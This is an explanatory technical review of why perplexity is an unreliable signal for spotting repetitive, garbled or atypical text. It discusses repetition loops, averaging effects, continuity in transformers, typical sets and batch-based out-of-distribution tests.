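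In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A model whose exact copying is suppressed may therefore still repeat itself in different words, which a count of repeated phrases would miss.

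Induction heads can extend a repeat once the model has returned to an earlier word, but they do not explain why it returned. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied loops that arose after ordinary prose. They gave Pythia, a family of open research models, the first 50 characters of sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection. Under greedy decoding, the model with 1.4 billion parameters fell into a loop on 82.5% of the prompts, compared with 98.9% for the 70-million-parameter model and 83.1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers then gave the model each looping phrase twice, without the preceding prose, and it always produced the same loop.

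The output was identical with and without the preceding prose, but its probabilities differed. After prose, the looping phrase was highly probable from its first repeat, whereas without prose its probability started low and climbed steeply. Two attention heads promoted the repeat in both conditions, but after prose they became strongly active only once the context held two copies. Many other heads contributed a little to the loops after prose, while a few strong heads drove the loops without it. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that at least two mechanisms can sustain a loop, and that copying takes over once the context contains text to copy.

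Part of the difference in probability comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers kept only prose that had already led the model into the looping phrase. They also inferred each head's role from the tokens it favoured and did not remove any heads to see whether the loops stopped. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division between a copying circuit that develops late in training and a fallback that appears early, in which attention concentrates on tokens with little information, such as line breaks.

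### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that models learn to repeat from the repetition in human text. They measure repetition as the share of two-token sequences in a passage that have already appeared in it. "The cat sat the cat ran" contains five such sequences, and one of them, "the cat", repeats an earlier one, so the passage scores 20%. The researchers sorted each of five text collections by this measure, divided it into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

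This comparison is limited because the more repetitive texts in a collection may also differ in subject or style. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the full collections. During training, they hid a random selection of the repeated phrases from the model's attention, which they call repetition dropout. As a control, they instead hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the share of repeated pairs in text generated by greedy decoding for three collections, with the perplexity of real Wikipedia text in the last column.

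| Training method | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 51.74% | 73.96% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 38.82% | 63.43% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 10.15% | 25.24% | 28.26 |
| (Human text) | 3.56% | 2.77% | 4.53% | – |

Hiding repeated phrases reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens did. The models in all three rows used the ordinary likelihood objective, so the objective alone cannot be the cause, contrary to what Welleck and colleagues believed. Li and colleagues argue that unlikelihood training works because it too discourages the model from learning to repeat. In their test, token-level unlikelihood training cut repeated pairs on Wikipedia from 47.05% to 36.77% and left perplexity almost unchanged at 21.93.

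Repetition dropout, however, leaves every repeat in the training text and changes only the model's ability to look back at them, so the result fits the induction-head account as well as it fits the data account. The two accounts are compatible, since a model needs repetitive data to learn that copying improves its predictions. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who found that the frequency of repeated token pairs in the training data determined whether induction heads formed at all.

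The training data also cannot explain why models trained on the same data repeat at different rates. Vera Zúñiga started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token, and let each model use only the last two tokens as context. Two Pythia models ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% and 46% of the starts, while GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba models of similar size, also trained on the Pile, did so from at most 5%. GPT-Neo and Pythia are both transformers from the same laboratory, so the type of network does not explain the difference either.

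These figures come from a very artificial setting. Vera Zúñiga reports that single-token loops disappeared in four of six models when the context grew to 16 tokens. The study can show that data and size do not fully explain repetition, but it cannot refute the findings of an experiment in which researchers changed the training and measured the result.

### A correct prediction inside an unusual text

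The model can be right about the next token under all of these explanations. Text that has repeated a sentence five times in a row is probably a chorus, a log file or a punishment exercise, so a sixth copy is a good prediction. Even so, people may rarely write the whole string. A detector should respond to that rarity, but most of the terms in the score reflect how easy each token is to predict once the repetition has begun.

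A rough calculation shows that repetition can lower perplexity even when it is rare. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a negative log-probability of 3.5 nats per token, or 70 nats in total, for a perplexity of 33. Suppose also that writers immediately repeat a sentence 0.02% of the time, as in the Wikipedia corpus. A model that matched this rate exactly would give the second copy a probability of 0.0002, or a negative log-probability of 8.5 nats, compared with about 70 for a new sentence of the same length. The text with two copies would therefore average (70 + 8.5)/40 = 1.96 nats per token, a perplexity of 7.1. Even a perfect model of human writing would give this unusual text a much lower perplexity than an ordinary one.

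The results for pure sampling suggest that GPT-2 Large gave loops about the right total probability, at least in texts of up to 200 tokens. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, 0.22% of the samples ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Greedy decoding ended in loops so often because it picks the most probable token at every step, and individual looping texts are very probable compared with other texts, even though loops are rare as a group.

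Copying also makes a model better at predicting ordinary writing. Repetition dropout raised the perplexity of real Wikipedia text from 21.98 to 28.26, whereas hiding random tokens raised it only to 23.50. Li and colleagues traced the benefit to words related to a text's topic. When they hid earlier occurrences of these words, the model gave later ones a clearly lower probability, while the probability of repeated function words and stock phrases such as "pair of" hardly changed.

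Olsson and colleagues give an example from the first page of *Harry Potter*. As induction heads formed, their model became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the passage. The same heads made it worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The scoring model's internal activity may not distinguish harmless repetition from loops either. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) searched Qwen models for features, meaning recurring patterns of activation, that rose sharply when a model began to repeat itself endlessly. Amplifying these features caused repetition in normal responses, and suppressing them reduced it in responses prone to loops. Unexpectedly, the same features were also active during normal repetition. A detector based on them would therefore also flag a song with a refrain or a table with identical entries.

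A stronger scoring model does not fix the low perplexity of repetitive text, since it should recognise repetition at least as well as a weaker one.

### Loops in current models

Larger models repeat themselves less, but size alone has not removed the problem. Li and colleagues found that repetition in greedily decoded text fell steeply as models in Meta's 2022 OPT family grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then fell little further, and was still high at 66 billion. Training on instructions and responses can help. Llama 2's share of repeated pairs fell from 47.79% to 15.08% when Meta's 2023 model was trained on a set of instructions with little repetition, but rose to 54.10% with a more repetitive set.

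Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, generated 256,000 texts with 16 recent open models of 3 to 671 billion parameters. They used short prompts without a topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate.

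The rate ranged across model families from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. The repeated phrases averaged 250 characters in Qwen's output, 218 in Llama's and 143 in DeepSeek's. They averaged only 42 in the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open family, largely because its loops often consisted of formatting marks. Looping began after about 3,000 characters on average in DeepSeek's texts and after more than 6,000 in Qwen's and GPT-OSS's, so a detector that scored only the first page would usually miss it.

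Kwon and Zou generated these texts with nucleus sampling at 0.9, not greedy decoding, and the texts were up to 4,096 tokens long. The 2019 experiments stopped at 200 tokens, too early for most of these loops to have started. Nucleus sampling can also make a loop permanent. If the model gives each token of a 20-token loop a probability of 0.95, pure sampling has a 64% chance of leaving the loop within one round. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 can't leave it, because the looping token is always the only one that can be sampled. This may be one reason over 96% of the degenerate texts ran to the length limit.

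The 6.8% figure is not an estimate for chatbots in normal use. When given the same prompts in a chat template, models tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted, which leaves little room for a loop. The study also includes no closed commercial models.

Loops do occur in practical systems. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the company Dharma-AI built to transcribe scanned documents. A looping transcription runs until it reaches the length limit, and in some tests one such request nearly doubled the computing time for a whole group of requests. The company trained its models to make good transcriptions more likely than looping ones, which cut the rate of loops by up to 87.6%. The two finished models still looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of pages in the company's own benchmark.

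## What an average over tokens hides

Repetition lowers a text's perplexity by filling the average with easily predicted tokens. The same averaging can hide a fault that affects only a few tokens. Suppose a 500-token document costs 3 nats per token, for a perplexity of 20.1. If a file conversion error then turns 20 of the tokens into garble that costs 9 nats each, the average becomes

(480 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 500 = 3.24 nats

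and the perplexity rises only to 25.5. On its own, the garbled passage would have a perplexity of about 8,100.

If the loss on a share s of the tokens rises by d nats per token, the perplexity grows by a factor of e^(s × d). Here s is 0.04 and d is 6, so it grows by 27%. The same 20 bad tokens would raise the perplexity from 20.1 to 66.7 in a 100-token text, but only to 20.6 in a 5,000-token report.

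Predictable text elsewhere in the document can completely cancel the fault's effect on perplexity. If 40 of the other tokens are copied boilerplate that the model predicts with almost no loss, they lower the total loss by 120 nats, the amount the garble added, and the perplexity returns to 20.1.

This arithmetic holds only if the garble doesn't change the loss on the other tokens. A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so a garbled passage could make all the later text harder to predict and raise the score much further. For long texts, this effect has a mathematical limit.

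### Small changes in long texts

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove that small changes to a text have only small effects on the predictions of many transformers. For any tolerance ε, there is a share δ such that the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε between any two texts that have the same length, end in the same token, and differ in at most δ of their tokens. The share depends on the model and the tolerance, but not on the length of the text. If δ were 1%, the guarantee would cover one changed token in a 100-token text and ten in a 1,000-token text.

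This property, called continuity, arises because an attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. The theorem assumes compact position embeddings, meaning the numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes. This keeps the weights between a maximum and a minimum above zero, so a few tokens cannot outweigh thousands of others. The difficult part of the proof concerns the beginning of a text, where a changed token can strongly affect the next few because there is little else to average. Rotary embeddings, which are common in current models, meet the assumption, but attention that scales with the logarithm of the text's length does not. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that writes out reasoning whose length grows with the input.

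Pasten and colleagues asked several models to continue a row of 190 zeros, then changed symbols at random positions. With one symbol changed, every model still predicted the same next token in all 100 trials. In a more practical test, they asked the models whether Python functions were free of syntax errors, using 100 pairs of functions that differed in one token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and Phi-4 never did. This test is weaker evidence for continuity, since a model may be bad at finding syntax errors.

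The theorem supports the assumption that a short garbled passage has little effect on predictions much later in a long document, but it does not give the length at which this holds for a particular model.

### A wrong copy with a low perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, use continuity to show that a model can get a text wrong while its perplexity on that text is very low. In their task, a model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and has to write out the same string. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, make four assumptions:

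- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, and it has compact position embeddings.
- It always outputs the most probable token.
- Its probabilities never fall below some tiny positive value, so no single error has an infinite cost.
- There is an endless string of bits of which it can copy every opening stretch, always giving the correct bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin.

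The proof takes the first N bits of this string and flips one of them. If N is large enough, continuity keeps the model's predictions so close to those for the original that the same bit remains the most probable at every step. The model therefore outputs the original string instead of copying the altered one, and gets the flipped bit wrong.

This error barely affects the log-perplexity of a long string. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, and N − 1 of the N terms in that average are almost the same for both strings. The flipped bit's term may be large, but it is bounded, so its contribution to the average shrinks as N grows. Suppose the model gives each bit it copies correctly a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit a probability of 0.0001. The log-perplexity of the altered string is 0.093 at 100 bits, 0.010 at 1,000 bits and 0.002 at 10,000 bits, compared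 with 0.001 for the original. If the model is completely certain of the original, the log-perplexity of the altered string approaches zero as N grows.

Veličković and colleagues compute log-perplexity by scoring each correct bit given what the model itself has written so far, whereas the standard definition scores each token given the actual text before it. A model that skipped a bit early on and copied the rest one place out of step could do much worse under their definition. The two definitions agree if the only error is in the last bit, because everything before it is correct. If the flipped bit comes earlier, the standard definition includes it in the context for the next prediction, and it may disturb that prediction too. This adds at most one more large term to the average, so the conclusion also holds for ordinary perplexity.

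Averaging also weakens the training signal. If the model copies the original perfectly, the correction from training on the altered string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

The result is less clear-cut when the model samples its output. A model that gives every correct bit a probability of 0.999 has about a 10% chance of at least one error in 100 bits, even on the original string. The paper's claims don't cover strings too short for continuity to tie the model's output closely to the original.

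Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction with two strings, one all zeros and the other all zeros except for a final 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. They tested the small transformer on up to about 120 bits and Gemma on up to about 1,000. In both models, the predictions for the two strings became more alike as the strings grew. The probability of the final 1 fell sharply, and the log-perplexities converged.

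Gemma's results were noisy because it cannot count reliably. It sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its reply too early, which distorted both the probabilities and the perplexities. The researchers drew dashed lines to show the overall trend, and Gemma's results support that trend but not a prediction at every length. Most of the tested lengths were far longer than those the small model was trained on, which may explain some of its errors.

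The theorem is about choosing between models, and the altered string is a valid input that the model handles badly. A detector instead uses a model to find faults in a text, but the averaging is the same. If the negative log-likelihood of a token has a maximum, a fixed perplexity cut-off above the normal level will miss a fault of a given size once the text around it is long enough.

Under the theorem, the fault can still show in the probabilities of individual tokens. When a row of zeros ends in a one, the model assigns that one a low probability because it assigns another zero a high probability, so the token's negative log-probability stands out even when the average hardly changes. Some prompt filters use this by scoring short windows of text. The theorem gives no estimate of how often averages hide faults in ordinary prose.

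### Accuracy and confidence

Veličković and colleagues also find a problem that has nothing to do with averaging over long texts. They consider a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, 1 − γ. If it is right in a share a of cases, its log-perplexity is

−a × log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × log γ

The formula rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it much more heavily in wrong ones. The table applies it to four imaginary models.

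| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to its choice | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.6 | 1.74 |
| B | 80% | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| C | 90% | 0.9 | 1.38 |
| D | 95% | 0.999 | 1.41 |

B has a lower perplexity than A, although it makes twice as many mistakes, because A assigns too little probability to its correct answers. C also has a lower perplexity than D, although D makes half as many mistakes. D would need an accuracy of about 95.3% to match C. The paper plots iso-perplexity curves, which join the combinations of accuracy and confidence that have the same perplexity. For a model that starts by guessing at random, many increases in confidence raise perplexity unless accuracy also rises by more than 5 to 10 percentage points, and complete confidence requires perfect accuracy.

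This is not necessarily a defect, because Model D gives its answers a 0.1% chance of being wrong when the true rate is 5%, and that error matters to anyone who relies on its probabilities. But perplexity is misleading when the user needs only the answers.

To see how often the problem arises in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the same lengths as in training, log-perplexity and a measure of accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so the copies with lower perplexity were nearly always better. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities and was among the most confident. These results come from copies of one small model on an artificial task, but they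 suggest that the scoring model with the lowest perplexity on familiar text may not be the best one for a detector to use on unfamiliar text.

### Averaging over selected tokens

Another explanation is that perplexity is sound and the mistake is to average over every token. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) defend this view for models that read long documents. Developers had been citing low perplexity as evidence that their models could use very long texts. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already found that low perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby words.

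Fang and colleagues first looked at a test in which a model has to find a number in a long prompt. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the distant text. Perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no relation to it.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so the researchers use a separate evaluator model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. It computes each token's probability twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

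- Its log-probability is more than 2 nats higher with the full text, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
- Its log-probability with the full text is above −2, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.135.

A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 with the full text meets both conditions. One that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 fails the second because it remains hard to predict. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition. LongPPL, the proposed replacement for perplexity, is the tested model's perplexity on only the key tokens, which are those that meet both conditions.

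The table shows the correlation between each measure, computed on 50 of these reports, and models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation near −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores. The weighted version keeps all the tokens but gives more weight to those that distant text makes easier to predict.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
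|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, weighted version | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The evaluator for this table had 72 billion parameters, but one with 8 billion worked about as well. LongPPL did not work when each model selected its own key tokens.

How well ordinary perplexity tracks performance depends on which models and tasks researchers compare. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found that perplexity generally tracked performance on long-text tasks among models that use exact attention rather than faster approximations. In a later test on short texts, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the results, while two versions of LongPPL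 had only 0.60 and 0.62. Averaging over few tokens also makes a score less stable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their LongPPL sometimes becomes extremely large.

Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL might avoid the dilution in their copying task, since it averages over far fewer tokens. But they argue that perplexity would still penalise confident models, because that problem arises even with a single answer.

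LongPPL would be a poor detector of garbled text because its second condition removes tokens that stay hard to predict, which would include all the 9-nat tokens in the 500-token example. A detector needs to keep the hardest tokens. If every normal token in that document has a loss of exactly 3 nats, averaging only the tenth of its tokens with the highest loss would give 5.4 nats, a perplexity of 221. Names, numbers and rare words also have high losses in real text, so the cut-off would have to be based on the same average in normal documents.

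Researchers have tried similar scores on the reasoning that language models write before answering. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) measures a model's confidence over short overlapping spans and averages the lowest 10%. This separated correct from incorrect reasoning better than the average over the whole text. But *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the same kind of score first got worse and then better as the spans became longer. The gain over a plain average can also be small. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), rankings based on the least probable tenth of the tokens had a correlation of 0.983 with rankings based on all the tokens.

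## Why the most probable text is not typical text

The most probable outcome can also be a very unusual one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, because each tail replaces a factor of 0.9 with one of 0.1. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 0.13. Someone who flips the coin 100 times should therefore expect about ten tails, and would get all heads only about once in 38,000 attempts.

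The negative log probability of a head is 0.15 bits, and that of a tail is 3.32 bits. The long-run average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits per flip, is the coin's entropy. A sequence with ten tails averages exactly this much per flip, while all heads averages 0.15 bits and all tails 3.32. A test that flags only improbable sequences would catch all tails but pass all heads as the most normal sequence.

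The typical set consists of the sequences whose average cost is close to the entropy H. For a chosen tolerance ε, a sequence x of length n belongs to it if

| −(1/n) × log P(x) − H | ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 0.16 bits, the typical set for 100 flips contains every sequence with 5 to 15 tails, which together have a probability of 94%. For 1,000 flips and the same tolerance, the typical set's probability is above 99.999%. It rises because, by the law of large numbers, the share of tails in a long sequence settles near 10%.

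Typical sequences have similar surprisal (negative log probability) per flip, but their probabilities can differ enormously. In *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his information theory textbook, MacKay (2003) prints fifteen random sequences from such a source. Their total surprisals range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits, so the most probable sequence is about 400 million times as probable as the least. The all-heads sequence has a surprisal of 15.2 bits, far below any of the fifteen.

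Some papers use "typical" differently. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a paper on AI-text detectors, uses it for text with a high likelihood under a reference model. By that definition, all heads would be the most typical sequence.

A sequence of all heads looks suspicious mainly because a two-headed coin would produce it every time. If the only concern were a swap to a fair coin, which gives too many tails, it would be right to test only for low probability. Testing for both unusually low and unusually high probability makes sense when the kind of abnormality is unknown. Someone who knows what kind to expect can use a likelihood ratio to compare the sequence's probability under the normal model with its probability under a model of that abnormality.

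### The most probable translation is often empty

A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, including an empty one that consists only of an end marker. Developers usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which can miss the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds it. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can drop an unfinished translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one so far.

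They ran it with a transformer on the 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test. The BLEU scores in the table measure overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

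For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The share was 25.8% for a larger and better transformer. This happened most often with long sentences, including nearly all those above 40 tokens.

The empty translation is the most probable because its probability has only one factor, the probability of ending immediately. Suppose a model gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.5, so the whole translation has a probability of about one in a billion. If the empty translation has a probability of one in a hundred million, it is ten times as probable as the good one, but sampling from the model would almost never produce it. Nearly all the probability can still be spread over a vast number of good translations.

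Stahlberg and Byrne tried forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence's length, but many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by length worked better. On the 48% of sentences used for this test, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

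Perplexity adjusts for length, so it doesn't favour empty text. An empty translation with a probability of one in a hundred million would have a perplexity of a hundred million, because the end marker is its only token. The loops that greedy decoding tends to produce have the lowest perplexity, so by this measure they look the most normal.

Stahlberg and Byrne see the empty translations as a massive failure of the models, but Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the single most probable output gives little information about a model's other predictions. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. On sentences from the same source as the training data, the distinct translations together accounted for an average of only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending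 on the language pair. Empty translations were rare, and the random translations matched human ones fairly well in length and choice of words. Beam search usually produced shorter translations and matched the training data less closely.

The coin example supports part of this reply, since the most probable sequence is unrepresentative even under a perfect model of the coin. But the spread of probability over many translations doesn't explain why the most probable one would be empty rather than just unusual. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that choosing the most probable translation is a poor rule, but treats the cause of bad top translations as a separate question. Stahlberg and Byrne mention one suggested cause, noise in the training data.

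### Well-rated text lies near the model's entropy

If typical text is what people normally write, readers should prefer text whose information content (its negative log-likelihood) is close to the entropy. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) call this the expected information hypothesis in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They tested it on stories from GPT-2 Medium and news summaries from BART, each fine-tuned for its task. The texts came from several decoding methods, including greedy decoding, beam search, nucleus sampling and pure sampling.

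For each story prompt or news article, the researchers estimated the entropy by drawing 100 random outputs from the model and averaging their information content. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method and task on scales from 0 to 7. They judged stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy. They also rated texts by human writers, which ranked first outright in 47% of cases.

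The information content of both the human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy. The worst-rated model texts had much less information, meaning that the model assigned them too high a probability. The pattern remained when the researchers divided information content by length, so short texts alone did not cause it. Human texts and the three best-rated model texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than random samples from the model (at the 1% level). Texts inside this range were also rated higher on average than those outside it.

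The evidence covers only one side of the hypothesis. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had much more information than the entropy, because every decoding method except pure sampling favours probable text. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that this left them without a representative sample of improbable texts. The low-information texts probably came mostly from greedy decoding and beam search, so the raters may have been reacting to repetition rather than to information content. All the texts were in English, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

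A detector built on this result would also need the prompt, because Meister and colleagues computed a separate entropy for each prompt. Someone checking an essay or a web page rarely knows what prompted it. Their range of one standard deviation would be too narrow to use as a cut-off. If the information content of normal texts followed a bell curve, about a third of those texts would fall outside that range.

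The formal theory of typical sets does not apply directly to language models. It assumes a source with a fixed entropy rate, which is the average negative log-probability per token that long samples approach. Meister and colleagues point out that language models aren't guaranteed to have such a rate, because their predictions can depend on all the preceding text and their texts end.

### Long generated texts have no common perplexity

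Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a result that needs no fixed entropy rate. Before each token, the model's probabilities for the next one have an entropy of their own, which is low after "the United States of" and high at the start of a new paragraph. If H₁ to Hₙ are these entropies for the n tokens of a generated text x, then

log-perplexity(x) − (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)/n → 0

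as the text gets longer, with a probability that approaches 1. The entropy at each step is, by definition, the average cost of the token that the model is about to draw. Some tokens cost more than this average and others less, and over a long text the differences cancel out. The coin is a special case in which every step has the same entropy.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The model draws the text at random, and the same model scores it with the same probabilities. Scoring with the full probabilities would break this condition if the generator had drawn only from the 50 most probable tokens.
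- Every token that can occur has a probability above some small fixed minimum, so no single cost can be unlimited.
- The prompt is fixed and the text is long. The theorem doesn't give a length at which the difference becomes negligible.

The theorem does not give the model a single normal perplexity, because the average entropy depends on the text. In the first version of the paper, Mudumbai and Bell (2024) had GPT-2 write texts of up to 512 tokens. The average entropy was about 3.5 bits per token when GPT-2 sampled from the 100 most probable tokens at each step and 1.5 bits when it sampled from the top four. In the examples shown, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the text's own average entropy, but the standard deviation was not negligible even at 512 tokens.

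They also had GPT-2 score a paragraph of their own and one by Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. Both paragraphs had a log-perplexity several standard deviations from the average entropy. The comparison therefore separated GPT-2's writing from other writing, including another AI system's. However, it used only a few selected texts, and the theorem does not cover how text from another source should score.

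One text generated by GPT-2 fell into a loop, and its log-perplexity and average entropy both dropped as it went on. When the next token is almost certain, its surprisal and the entropy at that step are both close to zero. The two averages therefore stay close, as the theorem requires, and a detector that compares a text only with its own average entropy won't flag the loop. Detecting it requires a reference value from other texts.

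### A test that checks both ends

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) use such a fixed reference in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They proposed the test after finding that image models gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs the models were trained on. Samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers, so the researchers suspected that house numbers were like the sequence of all heads, too probable to be typical. An earlier paper by Choi and colleagues had considered this explanation and concluded that it was not a crucial factor.

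The test works on a batch of M inputs that all come from the same source:

1. Estimate the entropy H as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data.
2. Draw many random batches of M inputs from normal data that the model was not trained on. For each batch, measure how far its average negative log-likelihood is from H, in either direction.
3. Set the cut-off ε at the distance that only 1% of these normal batches exceed.
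4. Flag a new batch x₁ to x_M if | (1/M) × (−log P(x₁) − … − log P(x_M)) − H | > ε.

One could estimate H by averaging over random samples from the model, but using the training data gave markedly better detection. The table shows the share of batches flagged in some of the experiments. The first row is for normal data, so its figures are false-positive rates.

| Model and training data | Batches tested | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
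|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With ten images per batch, the test caught every batch of house numbers, which a test for low likelihood would have missed. It failed on the letters at every batch size because their likelihoods under PixelCNN were almost the same as those of the clothing. The test did even worse with a Glow model trained on photographs of faces. The average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the entropy estimate than that of new faces, so no cut-off could flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the new faces. Checking for both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods cannot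 help when normal and abnormal data have the same average likelihood.

### Why the test is weak on a single text

Testing texts in batches makes the test stronger because averages vary less than single scores. Suppose normal texts have an average log-perplexity of 3 nats with a standard deviation of 0.5, and repetitive texts average 2.5 nats with the same spread. With bell-shaped distributions and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would flag 6% of single repetitive texts, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. The standard deviation of the average falls from 0.5 for single texts to 0.1 for batches of 25.

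A prompt filter or an essay checker has to classify each text separately. Pooling many users' texts would show only that something in the batch was wrong, and a few abnormal texts among many normal ones would barely change the average. Repetitive and garbled texts in the same batch could also cancel each other out.

One might treat a long text as a batch of tokens, the way Nalisnick and colleagues apply the definition of typicality to the separate dimensions of one input. This removes some of the randomness within the text, but not the differences between normal texts, such as a standard contract and a literary essay.

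Researchers have since adapted the idea to single inputs, though not for text. *SCOPED* (2025) does this for diffusion models, with a cut-off calibrated on normal data. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) discusses a measure of how steeply the log-likelihood changes around an image, and notes that the measure has done well on several benchmarks despite criticism of the typical-set explanation behind it.

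### Which entropy should a text be compared with?

The coin is one simple source, but a language model trained on much of the web has learned from a mixture of sources, and the average entropy of the mixture may describe none of them. Suppose half of the training text consists of templates and lists that average a loss of 1 nat per token, and the other half consists of articles that average 3.5 nats. The overall average is 2.25 nats, which is 1.25 nats away from both kinds of text. A tolerance wide enough to accept both would accept any text with a perplexity between 2.7 and 33. The Wikipedia passages with twelve copies of their last ten tokens had a mean perplexity of 4.8, so most of them would probably pass.

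A higher entropy also makes the typical set larger. By the formula that Nalisnick and colleagues cite, the maximum number of typical sequences grows exponentially with entropy. For 100-token texts, an increase of 0.1 nats per token multiplies that maximum by about 22,000. A larger set is more likely to contain the typical texts of another source, and the test cannot detect a source whose typical set lies entirely inside the model's.

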